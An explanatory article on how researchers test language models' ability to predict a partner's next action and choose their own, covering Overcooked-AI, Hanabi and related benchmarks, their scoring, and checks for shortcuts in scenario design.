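# Testing whether language models can predict a partner's next action and choose their own

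## What the tests ask a model to do

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends, and so predict what it will do. Psychologists began testing chimpanzees for it in the 1970s and later tested children. AI researchers now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents that work with people and each other. In one family of these tests, researchers give the model a scenario, which describes a single moment in a shared task. They then ask what the model's partner will probably do next and what the model itself should do.

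*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its tests with a scenario like this one from Overcooked-AI, a simplified video game in which two cooks make onion soup. A soup needs three onions. The pot already holds two, Bob is standing beside it with the third, and Alice, whose part the model plays, is holding nothing. Bob will almost certainly put his onion in the pot, which will start the soup cooking. Alice should therefore fetch a plate, because somebody will have to dish up the soup.

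Alice's right action depends on what Bob is about to do. Suppose the kitchen has a second pot and Bob is carrying his onion there instead. The first pot is still one onion short and won't cook until Alice brings one. She can carry only one object at a time, so she should now fetch an onion rather than a plate, even though the pot and her empty hands are the same as before.

Alice is the tested agent and Bob is her partner. Bob's policy is the rule by which he chooses actions from what he has observed, such as "take whatever I'm holding to the nearest pot with room". Alice's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given Bob's policy. The payoff is an expected one because she can rarely be certain what he will do. Suppose a plate trip sets the team back 8 timesteps if Bob goes elsewhere, and an onion trip sets it back 4 if Bob fills the pot himself. If *p* is the probability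 that Bob fills this pot, the expected delay is 8(1 − *p*) for the plate trip and 4*p* for the onion trip, so the plate trip is better whenever *p* is above two thirds. With Bob right next to the pot, *p* is close to 1, so Alice should fetch the plate.

Even if Alice predicts Bob's next action correctly, she needs to know more to decide whether to fetch a plate. She has to know that soup needs a plate, that she can reach the plate dispenser from her side of the kitchen, and how long the soup will take. If plates are two steps away and a second pot is empty, she might do better to start the next soup and come back. Situated reasoning means working out what an inference about the partner implies in a particular situation, given its layout, rules and available actions. A scenario therefore has to describe the situation in detail. Agashe and colleagues list what each cook is holding, how many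 onions are in each pot, and how far each cook is from every dispenser and pot. They give distances because language models read grid maps poorly. The model then picks from a list of actions, which in one sample question has thirteen options, including waiting and moving out of the way.

Overcooked-AI is a pure coordination game. All players receive the same payoff, so one player's mistake hurts everyone, especially if their teammates didn't predict it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the game as a research environment, and they illustrate the problem in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* with two small decision trees. In the first, an AI and a human are opponents. The AI assumes that the human will play well, takes the branch where it expects 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the second, the two share a payoff. The AI takes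 the branch where it expects 8 points, the human again makes a mistake, and they both get 1, the worst outcome available.

The best response can also differ from the tested agent's part in the ideal team plan. Carroll and colleagues describe a kitchen where the human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI faces a pot that still has room. The ideal plan is for the human to turn round and add an onion while the AI plates and delivers the soup. But the human looks ready to pick up a plate. An AI that plans for ideal play will keep walking towards its own dish dispenser, and the two will fail to coordinate. To avoid this, the AI has to predict what this particular human will do, including any mistakes.

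### The four games

Agashe and colleagues draw their scenarios from four pure coordination games, which differ a lot in how much of the partner's situation a player can see directly.

In Overcooked-AI, players move around a small grid kitchen with only onions, dishes and soups as objects. Dispensers provide an unlimited supply of onions and dishes. Players put three onions in a pot, where they cook for 20 timesteps. A player then puts the soup in a dish and takes it to the serving area, which earns every player 20 points. At each timestep, a player can step in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact" with the tile in front. Carroll and colleagues tested five layouts. In Cramped Room, the main challenge is to avoid collisions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone. Both players see the whole kitchen, so the only uncertainty is the other cook's next move. For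 language models, Agashe and colleagues replace single steps with larger choices, such as picking up an onion from a particular dispenser, and software converts each choice into movements.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 up to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5, for 50 cards in total. If a player discards a 5, the team can't complete that stack. On a turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. A hint identifies every card of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand and uses up one of eight shared tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25,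 but scores zero if it loses all three lives. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a game allows at most 29 hints, too few to give players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Players therefore have to infer intentions from hints. If Alice points out Bob's only red card without telling him its rank, Bob may still infer that he can play it now, because she would otherwise have had little reason to mention it.

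Collab Capture is a chase through a maze of connected rooms. Two players try to catch an adversary in as few moves as possible, and the adversary always moves away from them greedily. Doors join some of the rooms, and the button for each door is in a different room from the door. Only the players can press the buttons. Sometimes the players should close in from both sides. At other times, one player should stop chasing and press a button to let the partner through or block the adversary's escape. This helps only if the partner will be in position to take advantage of it.

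In Collab Escape, an adversary chases the players, who must repair two generators in different rooms to open an exit gate. Both players win if either one gets out. Agashe and colleagues state that both lose if the adversary catches either player. This rule seems to conflict with one of their sample questions, in which Alice can finish the last repair just before the adversary reaches her and the model must judge whether Bob could then escape. A player may need to lure the adversary away from their partner, or keep repairing while the partner runs. The choice depends on where the partner is and what the partner is trying to do.

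### The classic false-belief question

Most older tests of theory of mind include no question like "what should you do?" In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) defined theory of mind as attributing mental states to oneself and others, and noted that one can use these attributions to predict behaviour. They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor in difficulty, for example in a locked cage. With each tape they offered several photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a key. The chimpanzee consistently chose the right photograph. It had to recognise what would help the actor, but it had no task of its own to coordinate with the actor's.

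The best-known test for children is the Sally-Anne task, which goes back to the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Sally hides an object in one place and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who points to the original place understands that Sally has a false belief. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, describe a consistent pattern over hundreds of replications, in which three-year-olds point to where the object really is and children tend to answer correctly from about four and a half to five.

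"Where will Sally look?" is close to "What will Bob do next?", since both call for a prediction of behaviour. (Some versions of the task refer directly to what Sally will think.) But the child never has to find the object, help Sally find it, or do anything else whose success depends on Sally's belief. The two-question format adds a choice of action whose success depends on the partner. At least in Overcooked-AI, it also shifts the emphasis from false beliefs to intentions, because both cooks can see everything and Bob has no mistaken belief about the onions for Alice to detect.

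The contrast holds for the classic task but not for all of developmental psychology. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review of this research, also covers false-belief tests in which the participant responds by fetching or moving an object or helping to open a box. These tests are more like the Overcooked question.

Psychologists also disagree about what a wrong answer to the Sally-Anne question means. Ghrear and colleagues gave 230 children aged three to six two versions of the task. The children learned where the object had gone in the standard version but learned only that somebody had moved it in the other. Three-year-olds did significantly better in the second version, where they matched five- and six-year-olds. This suggests that younger children usually fail at least partly because they have trouble setting aside what they know, rather than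 because they have no concept of a false belief. Likewise, a model that sends Alice for the wrong object may have predicted Bob's action correctly but got the distances wrong.

### Saying and doing

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish two abilities that everyday talk about theory of mind treats as one. Literal theory of mind is the ability to correctly state or predict another agent's mental state or behaviour when asked. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own actions well to a particular partner. Their example is Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who plays Rock every round. A player who predicts Rock has literal theory of mind, but has to keep playing Paper to show functional theory of mind.

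Tests designed for humans assume that people use their predictions when they act. For example, somebody who knows that Rock is coming will play Paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that one cannot assume this of a language model, which may give a prediction in answer to one question and choose its move without using it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this mismatch the "knowing-doing gap."

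A correct choice of action also doesn't prove that the model correctly predicted its partner's action. A player might learn that Paper keeps winning and never represent the opponent at all. Riemer and colleagues count this as functional theory of mind because they define the ability by behaviour rather than mechanism. In the kitchen, a model could pick the plate by following a crude habit ("pot nearly full, get plate") without considering Bob.

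The question about Bob's next move tests literal theory of mind. I think the question about Alice's move only partly tests functional theory of mind, because the model names one action, no partner reacts, and the model never has to adjust to how this particular Bob behaves.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter because functional success requires agents to physically complete a task in a simulated household they share. Each agent has private information and can send only a limited number of messages. At the end, the agents answer separate questions about what the others know.

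### What the tests are for

One use of these tests is choosing a model for a team of agents. In 2023, Agashe and colleagues tested models on their first set of 18 scenarios, then used GPT-4 in full games because it had scored best. Asking each candidate a few questions takes much less computing than running whole games with it. A poorly chosen model can fail in ordinary ways. Juneja and colleagues list agents that broadcast information everyone already has, fail to anticipate what a collaborator will do, or sit idle waiting for instructions they don't need.

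In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), one agent plays a robot and another plays a human. They work on a joint task and predict each other's next action. The scoring distinguishes predicting the right type of action (placing something, say) from also predicting the right details (placing the cup on the table). How well the agents solved tasks did not predict how well they modelled their partners, so general ability is apparently a poor substitute for a test of this kind.

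The other main use is to judge whether a model will anticipate the actions of the people it works with. Often it has never trained or played with them, a situation researchers call zero-shot coordination. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) provides records of human collaboration for this purpose. The model receives a participant's past behaviour and a persona profile, and predicts what that person does next. In a companion task it predicts the person's mental state, which helps show whether it understands the collaboration or is only matching patterns in earlier moves.

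Human data matters here because a model can sometimes predict a partner by working out what it would do in the partner's place. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* offers this "self-projection" as a plausible explanation of how agents predict each other once they share the same information about objects. It should work well when the partner is a copy of the same model, but it is much less reliable with a person, who may go for the plate when the ideal plan called for an onion.

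## The first suites, from 18 scenarios to 198 questions

Researchers tested game-playing agents in single awkward situations before they tested language models that way. Agashe and colleagues credit the idea to Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), who developed it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* for neural networks that had learned Overcooked-AI by playing it repeatedly. They wanted to know how well such an agent would perform with new partners and in new situations. Its average score was a poor guide, since an agent can do well in most games and still fail badly in rare ones. Games with real people didn't help much either, because the human players in early trials varied so much that the researchers would have needed a huge sample to learn anything.

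Programmers face a similar problem with software that works on nearly every input but fails on a few. They write unit tests, which give the program one tricky input each and compare the output with the correct one. Knott and colleagues wrote similar tests for kitchen partners. They brainstormed awkward situations and turned each into one or two starting positions where the right behaviour would be obvious to a human with time to think. They found more situations by watching trained agents play and by playing with them in deliberately odd ways. They dropped a situation if they couldn't find a version with one clearly correct behaviour, but this was fairly rare.

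Five of the ten kinds of test concern the state of the kitchen. For example, if there is a finished soup on a counter, the agent should deliver it, whoever its partner is. In three more, the right behaviour depends on the partner. For example, if both players are holding an onion and the partner is closer to the pot, the agent should put its onion down on a counter. In the last two, the partner has stopped moving or is acting at random, and the agent should take over the partner's tasks.

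Knott and colleagues wrote several versions of each test, changing details such as where the players stand and where objects lie on the counters, because a learned agent may pass one version and fail the next even though nothing relevant has changed. They ran the tests 50 times and used the share of successes as the score. None of the trained agents scored above 65%. The tests also revealed improvements that average scores had missed. When the researchers started an agent's training games from positions that had come up between human players, the agent generally passed more tests, but its average score with a set of simulated partners stayed level or fell.

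Knott and colleagues point out that even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent is robust, because no suite covers every situation. They also ran a hand-built planning agent through the tests. They expected it to do badly when the partner had stopped moving or was acting at random, because noticing either takes memory, and this agent had almost none. It scored 75% on those tests, higher than the trained agents, which did have memory. Apparently an agent can often pass a "memory" test without remembering anything, and it could likewise pass a "theory of mind" test without theory of mind.

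### The 18 scenarios of 2023

In October 2023, Agashe and colleagues described such moments to language models in text. Their LLM-ToM-Reasoning test set has 18 scenarios that require reasoning about a partner. The scenarios are based on the goals and structure of three games, Overcooked-AI, Collab Capture and Collab Escape.

They picked the scenarios by hand and call them "pivotal". In each one, the model has to consider what its partner might do next and then choose an action that leads only indirectly to the best outcome. For example, Alice goes to get a plate while Bob adds the last onion.

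Each time, the researchers asked the model to analyse the current state, infer the partner's next action and give the best action for itself. They wrote the correct answers by hand and compared each response with them by hand. They also cross-checked the scenarios to ensure that humans got all of them right.

They calculated two scores from the responses. The theory-of-mind score is the share of scenarios in which the model correctly predicted the partner's action. The situated-reasoning score covers the model's own next action and, as Agashe explains in a December 2023 master's thesis, its analysis of the scenario. This gives a marker some room for judgement when a sensible analysis is followed by a doubtful choice. Having the model choose from a list of options would remove that room.

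The order of the requests probably helped the models. Each model described the situation and wrote down what it expected Bob to do before choosing its own action, so it could use both answers in its choice. The thesis makes a similar point about full games, where the model's written explanation works as a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. A model that does well under these conditions can use a prediction it has already written, but it might not make one without being asked.

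These scenarios only require a language model to name the right behaviour, whereas the 2021 unit tests require an agent to complete it in a running game within a time limit.

### What the model sees

The model receives a text description of the kitchen, with no picture. Software generates the description from the state of the game, listing inventories, pots and distances. Each distance is the number of steps on a player's shortest path to a place. The description also notes when a player can't reach a place or when the other player is in the way.

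For each pot, the text also shows whether it is on and whether the soup is cooking, cooked or not yet started. It describes the counters, including the shared ones players use to pass things to each other. There are usually many empty kitchen counters, so the software lists only the closest.

A rule-based program then selects which actions to offer. The full vocabulary for Overcooked-AI has 16 kinds of action, from picking up an onion to moving out of the way. If Alice is carrying an onion, she can't pick up a plate or serve soup, so the program removes those options. That leaves her with roughly five kinds: putting the onion in a pot, leaving it on a shared counter, leaving it on an ordinary counter, waiting, and moving away.

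In the scene with the nearly full pot, the model would read that Bob is holding an onion, that he is 0 steps from the pot, and that the pot has 2 of its 3 onions. The software has already found the routes, counted the onions and applied many of the rules. The model still has to infer that Bob means to put his onion in this pot, that the soup will then start cooking, and that somebody will need a plate.

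This help keeps map-reading mistakes from obscuring what the model understood about Bob, but it also means that a good score reflects the model together with software written for this game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) makes a broader criticism of earlier work on coordination between language models. According to its abstract, that work depends on specialised scaffolding (the software around the model) that independent agents are unlikely to adopt, and it tends to overfit narrow tasks such as Overcooked.

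The description also omits some evidence a human player would use. It gives Bob's distance from everything but not the direction he is facing or where he has just been. In full games, Agashe adds a list of the model's own recent actions, but not Bob's. The model therefore has to predict Bob's actions mainly from what a sensible cook would do. A single moment doesn't show whether Bob is stubborn or has walked away from the keyboard, so the unit tests that depend on a partner's past behaviour have no real counterpart here.

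### The 2023 results

Agashe and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. They also tested Vicuna-33B and Vicuna-13B, open models built on Meta's LLaMA with 33 billion and 13 billion parameters. All four models are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest.

GPT-4 did best on both measures. Agashe and colleagues call its performance "almost human-level", and the thesis describes "an almost perfect score". Neither gives an exact figure, because both show the scores only as bars in a chart. With 18 scenarios, one mistake would mean a score of 94% and two would mean 89%, and either could reasonably count as almost perfect. Agashe did not consider the other three models suitable for longer games because they gave too few correct answers.

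The comparison with humans is weaker than it sounds. The researchers had made sure that humans could solve every scenario, so the human score was 100% by design. "Almost human-level" therefore means that GPT-4 came close to full marks, not that it nearly matched people seeing the scenarios for the first time.

The 18 scenarios were enough for choosing a model to play full games. (A later section works out the error margins.) But the best model scored almost full marks, so the set could hardly show if another model was better. And when a weaker model chose the wrong action, no separate question showed whether it had misjudged Bob or misunderstood the kitchen.

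### CoordinationQA

In 2024, Agashe and colleagues introduced a larger suite called CoordinationQA. The paper appeared in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference. The suite has 66 scenarios: 25 from Overcooked-AI, 28 from Hanabi and 13 from the two Collab games. The researchers again chose the scenarios, wrote the questions and labelled the answers by hand. They removed anything that seemed ambiguous, as Knott and colleagues had done, and kept only questions with what they considered a clear best answer. (Some of the remaining questions are still open to dispute, which a later section discusses.)

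Each scenario comes with three multiple-choice questions, for 198 in total. An environment comprehension question tests whether the model understands the situation. A theory-of-mind question is about the partner's intentions or needs. A joint planning question is "What is the best next action?", which a model also has to decide on every turn of a full game.

One sample scenario is set in a divided kitchen, where Alice can reach the onions and plates but only Bob can reach the pots. One pot is full and cooking, and the other is empty. Bob is standing next to both, holding an onion, and another onion is on a shared counter. The sample comprehension question is how many more onions the full pot needs. The answer is none, because the description lists its contents as "3 out of 3 onions". A theory-of-mind question about the same moment might be what Bob will do with his onion, and he will presumably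 put it in the empty pot. A planning question might be what Alice should do meanwhile. This is the hardest of the three because she could fetch either a plate for the soup that is cooking or another onion for the next one.

The comprehension questions fill a gap in the 2023 set. If a model gets the planning question wrong but correctly identifies what is in the pots, a basic misreading of the kitchen is a less likely explanation. Misreading is still possible, because each comprehension question covers only one detail of the scenario and the plan may depend on another.

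#### What Hanabi adds

Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so Alice has to think about what Bob knows as well as what he intends. This makes Hanabi a better source of questions about beliefs than Overcooked-AI. The Hanabi questions also have a different form, so the theory-of-mind score measures something different in Hanabi.

For the other three games, the theory-of-mind question is what the partner will do next. Hanabi has two versions of the question. In one, the model has to say what information Bob needs. A sample question shows the start of a game, when all five stacks are empty. Bob holds the white 1, the white 4 and three other cards that he can't play yet. The model has to choose a hint that will let him know to play a card. A hint about white would point to two cards, only one of which is playable. A hint about rank 1 is better because it would point to the white 1 alone,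 and any 1 can be played on an empty stack.

Choosing a good hint requires thinking about how Bob will interpret it, but the answer is still an action for Alice to take, much like the answer to a planning question. So in 28 of the 66 scenarios, the answer to the theory-of-mind question isn't a prediction of the partner's next action.

In the other version, the model is asked what it can infer from Bob's last action. The sample question doesn't state that action, but it does list what Alice's cards could be, given all the hints so far. One card can only be the white 5, which is listed further down as the next card for the white stack. A model can get from those two lines to "play that card" without considering why Bob acted as he did.

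As in the kitchen, the software does some of the reasoning for the model. Agashe and colleagues have it list the next playable card for each stack, because models often failed to work this out. It also lists what Bob believes each of his cards could be, so the model doesn't have to track this itself. Tracking what another player knows is a large part of what people usually mean by theory of mind. The model still has to use the information, for example by seeing which hint would resolve Bob's uncertainty.

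#### How much guessing would achieve

The number of options and the odds of guessing correctly vary a lot from question to question. These are the sample questions Agashe and colleagues print, plus one Hanabi turn from their description of full games.

| Sample | Options | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Collab Escape: could Bob escape? | 3 | 33% |
| Collab Capture: best next action | 4 | 25% |
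| Overcooked-AI: onions still needed | 5 | 20% |
| Hanabi: which hint to give | 7 | 14% |
| Hanabi: what to infer from Bob's action | 10 | 10% |
| Overcooked-AI: Bob's next action | 13 | 8% |
| Hanabi: best action on one turn of a full game | 16 | 6% |

If these numbers are typical, and the Hanabi theory-of-mind questions split evenly between the two versions, random guessing would get about 13% of the theory-of-mind questions right. It would get about 10% of the planning questions right. These are rough estimates. The researchers also ran their own random baseline and plotted it alongside the models.

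The models tested included OpenAI's GPT models, Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Mixtral. Each model answered every question in three separate trials, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The repetition shows how consistent a model is, but it doesn't make the suite any larger.

Software now marked the answers using fuzzy string matching. It accepted text that closely matched the correct option, so an answer with a stray word or full stop could still be marked correct. This is much faster than marking by hand, but many of the options are almost identical. "Pick up onion from s1" and "pick up onion from s2" differ by one character, so the matching has to allow for a stray full stop while still distinguishing those two.

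#### GPT-4-turbo's scores

The best model was GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Of the 66 questions of each type, it correctly answered more than 80% on comprehension, 54% on theory of mind and less than 40% on planning.

All three scores are well above chance, but they drop a lot from one question type to the next. The comprehension questions tend to have fewer options, which makes lucky guesses more likely, but this explains only a small part of the drop. A model that could answer 75% of the questions and picked at random on the rest would score 80% with five options per question and 77% with thirteen.

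The drop is roughly as expected if a good plan depends on understanding both the situation and the partner. If a model gets the situation right 80% of the time and the partner right 54% of the time, and the two are independent, it will get both right 43% of the time, which is close to GPT-4-turbo's planning score. This check is rough because the comprehension question may not cover the facts that matter for the plan, and a model can pick the right action for the wrong reason. A later section covers how the scores correlate across models.

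Some of the open models did worse at planning than the random baseline. Some may have planned worse than guessing by consistently choosing a tempting wrong answer, such as adding an onion to a pot that Bob is about to fill. Others may have lost points because their answers were unusable. The random baseline always picks one of the options, whereas a weak model might give a rambling answer, name two actions or invent one that isn't on the list, and the matching software would probably mark it wrong. A model could also score slightly below the baseline by chance, especially when guessing would get only six or seven of the 66 questions right.

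### Why 54% isn't a decline from "almost human-level"

GPT-4 scored much lower in 2024 than in 2023, but the figures can't show a decline because the researchers had changed the questions, the way models answered them and the version of GPT-4. In 2023, GPT-4 was almost perfect at both predicting its partner's actions and choosing its own. In 2024, a newer version was right only 54% of the time when predicting and less than 40% of the time when choosing.

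The Hanabi questions are the most obvious change, but they probably don't explain the whole difference. Suppose GPT-4-turbo had done about as well on the three games that both suites share as GPT-4 apparently did in 2023, and had got 90% of those theory-of-mind questions right, or about 34 out of 38. Since it got about 36 right in total, it would have answered only one or two of the 28 Hanabi questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. That is hard to believe, because GPT-4-turbo could finish whole games of Hanabi with a reasonable score. More likely, it also got a good number of questions wrong on the other games.

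The new scenarios from those games may have been harder. There were 38 rather than 18, and the researchers were now looking for edge cases.

The format may also have lowered scores. In 2023, the model wrote its analysis, prediction and choice in a single response, and a person judged whether they were right. In CoordinationQA, the planning question is separate and doesn't include a request to predict Bob's next action first. The model also has to choose one option from a list that can include several plausible ones. A human marker might accept "he'll get another onion" as a prediction, but in CoordinationQA the model also has to pick the right dispenser or counter.

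GPT-4-turbo may also have been worse at this than the June 2023 version of GPT-4, though nothing in the two results specifically suggests it. Testing this would require giving both versions the same scenarios in the same format.

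## Choosing scenarios in which the partner matters

The main requirement for a scenario is that the best action depends on what the partner does. Otherwise, a model can ignore the partner and still get full marks. Some of the 2021 unit tests didn't meet this requirement. In one, a finished soup is on the counter, and the agent should deliver it whatever the partner does, so its choice doesn't show whether it took the partner into account.

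In *Evaluating Multi-Agent Coordination Abilities in Large Language Models*, Agashe, Fan and Wang (2023) aimed to pick 18 scenarios in which the partner matters. They relied on their own judgement, though, and a scenario that makes a person think about the partner may still have an answer that a model can reach without doing so.

### Measuring how much the partner matters

Riemer and colleagues propose a measure based on regret, the payoff a player loses by not playing the best response. Two partners are drawn at random from all those the player might face, and the player uses the best response to the first against the second. The total regret, divided by the number of turns and averaged over many draws, is the expected regret per turn from preparing for one partner and meeting another.

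In symbols, this is the expected value of Δ(s, b₁, π₂, T) / T, where s is the starting position, b₁ is the best response to the first partner, π₂ is the second partner's policy, T is the number of turns and Δ is the total regret. If this value is zero, a player who has prepared for one partner will do just as well with any other.

One example is Rock, Paper, Scissors against partners who each play the same move every time. A win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who has prepared for a partner who always plays Rock will play Paper every time.

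| The partner actually plays | Points from Paper | Points from the best response | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The three partners are equally likely, so the average regret is (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.0 point per round. Preparing for Paper or Scissors gives the same average.

The calculation also works for a single scenario. In the kitchen with the nearly full pot, a wasted plate trip delayed the team by 8 timesteps and a wasted onion trip delayed it by 4. Suppose half of all possible partners would fill the pot. Half the time, Alice meets the kind of partner she has prepared for and loses nothing. She loses 8 timesteps a quarter of the time and 4 timesteps the remaining quarter, for an average loss of 3. If 95% of partners would fill the pot, the average loss is only about 0.6. The average loss therefore depends on both the kitchen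 and which partners the test writer considers possible.

A good scenario needs both high expected regret and evidence about which partner the player has. In the first round of Rock, Paper, Scissors, Alice can't know which partner she has, so no move is better than another. She can find out over many rounds, which is how Riemer and colleagues tested models, with results covered in a later section. A scenario that shows a single moment has to include the evidence, such as the onion in Bob's hands.

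The measure can also mislead when several responses are equally good. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. The button lights a numbered bulb, and whether the number is odd or even depends only on the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can succeed with every possible Alice by checking whether the number is odd or even. But when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, each Bob learned only the bulbs that its own Alice tended to light, and did badly with the other Alices.

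The Bob who memorised a few bulbs and the Bob who learned the rule are both playing a best response to their own Alice. The game seems to depend heavily on the partner if the calculation uses the first Bob, but the expected regret is zero if it uses the second. A test writer should use the best response that also does well with other partners. Otherwise, the measure will count poor preparation as a need to adapt.

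### Hiding the partner in Overcooked

Agashe and colleagues report a more direct check in the April 2024 version of the CoordinationQA paper. They had a language model play full games of Overcooked-AI but withheld its partner's inventory and position. The team made about one fewer delivery in 100 timesteps in each of the two layouts tested, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages.

This loss is hard to interpret. In the 2023 experiments, pairs of GPT-4 agents delivered 11 soups in 400 timesteps in Cramped Room and 14 in Asymmetric Advantages, or about three per 100 timesteps. At that rate, one delivery is roughly a third of the total for 100 timesteps, but it is also the smallest loss the score can show. A team that finishes a soup at timestep 101 instead of 99 loses a whole delivery. Some of the loss may also have come from collisions, since a model without Bob's location will have trouble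 avoiding him.

Either way, the team could apparently still make most of its deliveries. The model's input showed the pots filling up, and it usually makes sense to bring whatever a pot needs next. This suggests that most moments in an ordinary game would make poor test questions, because a model that ignored Bob would probably get many of them right if researchers sampled them at random.

Changing partners also matters least in those two layouts. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately in each layout, then compared how well they played with copies of themselves and with each other.

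| Layout | Score with a copy | Score with another agent | Gap | Gap after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

The large gaps in the other three layouts don't necessarily mean that those layouts are full of partner-dependent moments. For the broader training (last column), Gessler and colleagues started games from positions that had come up when different agents played together. The agents still practised only with copies of themselves, but the gaps shrank a lot. Many of the original failures therefore came from unfamiliar positions, as with the memorised bulbs, rather than from partners who needed a different response.

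Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked isn't suitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Because both cooks can see the whole kitchen, each can work out a good plan for the team and carry out its own part. They get in each other's way only if their plans are incompatible. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) measured how much each player relied on the other's actions in games with people. It found consistently little reliance, even in teams that included highly rated agents, so a high score did not guarantee cooperation.

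Overcooked can still supply good scenarios if researchers search for them or redesign the kitchen. Agashe and colleagues redesigned it in 2023 with a layout called Gated Delivery. Gates block the serving area, and a cook who is holding a soup can't open them. Each gate stays open only briefly, so the other cook has to open it at the right time. Whether Alice should walk to the gate therefore depends on whether Bob is bringing a soup. With the usual instructions, the GPT-4 agents delivered nothing in 400 timesteps, but they delivered nine soups when the instructions also told them to help their partner if the situation demanded it.

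OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' new version of the game, limits what each cook can see. For example, one cook may have to infer the current recipe from what the other is doing.

### A shortcut in a Hanabi question

Hanabi has hidden information, but questions about the game can still have shortcuts. In the CoordinationQA sample about Bob's last action, the model can find the answer without considering Bob, because the description lists the white 5 both in Alice's hand and as the next card for the white stack.

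Answering the question would require reasoning about Bob if the description stated that he had just pointed out Alice's only white card, without giving the card's rank. Alice could work out from the stacks, the discard pile and Bob's hand that the only white cards left are two 1s and the 5. Based on those cards alone, the chance that hers was the 5 would be only one in three. Her best reason to play it would be that Bob had chosen to point it out.

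### Checking a scenario for shortcuts

A test writer can start by deleting Bob's inventory, position and recent actions from each question and asking it again. If the model gets the right answer about as often as before, it probably doesn't need information about Bob. (A later section covers the opposite check, in which researchers reveal every agent's hidden information to all the others.) This check is easy to run, but it can make a question that depends on Bob look as if it doesn't. In the scenario with the nearly full pot, a model might still send Alice for a plate by default, even though a plate would be wrong if Bob were going elsewhere.

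The next check is to change only the partner's state, so that a different answer is right. If Bob is standing by the nearly full pot with an onion, Alice should fetch a plate, but if he is holding a plate instead, she should fetch an onion. Her options stay the same because they depend on what she is holding and what she can reach. A model that ignores Bob will give the same answer both times, so it will score zero if a pair counts only when both answers are right. Random guessing among five options would get 4% of pairs right.

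It also helps to include a version in which something about Bob changes but the right answer doesn't. For instance, he might be one step further from the serving area. This catches a model that switches its answer whenever the text about Bob changes.

A model could pass all of these checks with a rule about kitchens, such as "if he has the onion, get the plate". The writer can test for this by restating the same problem in a setting where that rule doesn't apply. Suppose a machine seals a parcel once it contains three books, and the parcel then needs a label. The parcel contains two books, and Bob is standing next to it with the third. Alice should fetch the label. If Bob has the label instead, she should fetch a book.

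### Predicting what somebody will do without a crucial fact

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take account of what a person doesn't know. In one of its stories, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside somebody who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark notices only that the stick hasn't come back. The model has to predict whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911. The correct answer is that he will look for Rufus, because he can't know about the injured person.

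The set has 500 questions like this, each with two options. The researchers started from short stories on two websites. GPT-5 found or added a fact that a character couldn't know and wrote the options, and human annotators checked the results. The questions never ask what the character knows, because this would tell the model what to pay attention to. The stories average 93 words, so a model has little to keep track of.

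Guessing would get 50% of the questions right. Open-weight models scored between 47% and 57%, GPT-4o scored 49%, and GPT-5 scored at most 58%. GPT-5.4 did slightly better, with 61%. Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-4.5-Opus were clearly above chance, with 67% and 69%. But two human annotators got 92% on 50 questions each. Longer reasoning didn't clearly help the models.

The best reply is that models may have this ability but use it only when prompted. When Yang and colleagues told models to focus on what the characters knew, scores rose by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%. A model that needs such a reminder is a less useful partner, since real situations rarely provide one. But a test that starts with a question about what Bob will do may provide that reminder.

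Models may also give some of the wrong answers because they predict where the story is going rather than what Mark will do first. A bleeding stranger mentioned in a story usually turns out to matter, and Mark may well call 911 after he finds Rufus.

The set also has no flipped pairs, in which a second version of the scenario lets the character learn the missing fact. The right answer is always what the character would do without the fact, so a model could get full marks by always choosing the option that doesn't use it. The instruction to focus on knowledge may have encouraged this. In a flipped version, Mark would follow the dog and see the injured person himself, so calling 911 would be the right answer.

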